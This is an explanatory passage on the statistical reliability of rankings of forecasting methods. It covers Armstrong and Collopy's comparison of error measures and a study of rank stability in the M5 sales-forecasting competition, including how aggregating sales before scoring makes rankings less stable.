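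The average correlations given earlier range from 0.20 for the RMSE to 0.70 for the share of series on which a method beats the no-change forecast, but the individual correlations varied widely. For the RMSE, the correlation was 0.54 for annual series six years ahead but −0.13 for quarterly series eight quarters ahead.

Their estimate that the RMSE needs 170 series to match the share's result with 18 comes from r√(N − 1), a formula for the significance of a rank correlation. For the share, r = 0.82 and N = 18, which gives 3.38. For the RMSE, r = 0.26, so N must be about 170 to give the same value. But N should be the number of items ranked, which was 11 methods, so 170 is only a rough indication.

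Armstrong and Collopy also compared the rankings produced by six error measures. The average rank correlation between the measures rose from 0.34 with 18 annual series to 0.68 with all 90. The correlation between the RMSE and the median relative error rose from −0.31, which means their rankings tended to run in opposite directions, to 0.79. Much of the disagreement between measures on the small sample was therefore due to chance.

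### Adding up sales before scoring

The M5 competition had far more data, with 30,490 series of daily sales of single products in single shops, plus totals at 11 higher levels. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* tests whether its ranking was reliable. The researchers randomly split the product series into halves, ranked the same methods on each half and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They call the average correlation over 76 splits the rank stability. For the competition's top five methods, the rank stability under the official measure was only 0.29.

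The next table gives the stability for the top 50 methods, with and without the official weights based on sales in dollars.

| Sales figures | Official measure | Without sales weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each product in each shop, daily | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Total sales, daily | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total sales over all 28 days | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| All 12 levels combined | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Adding up sales before scoring made the ranking less stable. When thousands of products are scored separately, luck with one product hardly matters. When their sales are added up, errors on different products cancel, leaving mostly each method's tendency to forecast too high or too low. If sales are also summed over all 28 days, each method has a single error. Multiplying its forecasts by the right constant would make that error zero, even if the forecasts for individual products were bad.

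Combining the levels gave lower stability than any single level had under the official measure. The researchers suggest that the levels rank the methods differently, so a small change in the data can change which level determines the combined ranking.

Even the high figures may be too optimistic, because both halves of a split cover the same 28 days. An unusual week affects both halves, just as an epidemic affects neighbouring ages. When the researchers compared the first 14 days with the last 14, the official measure's correlation for all levels combined was −0.14, so methods that did well in the first fortnight tended to do slightly worse in the second. The longer horizon could explain part of this. For single products in single shops, the correlation was still 0.74.

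### Stable rankings of the wrong thing

As the researchers point out, ranking methods alphabetically by name would give a stability of 1 without measuring accuracy. In their own results for single products in single shops, the symmetric MAPE had a stability of 1.00, the highest of all the measures. Yet every method's forecasts scored best on this measure when multiplied by zero, which amounts to forecasting no sales at all.

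Armstrong and Collopy rated the share of series on which a method beats the no-change forecast as good for reliability but poor for decisions because it ignores the size of the errors. They gave the RMSE the opposite ratings.

If a retailer needs to know total sales, the relevant ranking of methods is the one based on errors in forecasting total sales. That ranking is less stable than the one based on errors for single products, but testing the methods over more months would make it more certain. The ranking based on single products is relevant to choosing the best method for restocking shelves.
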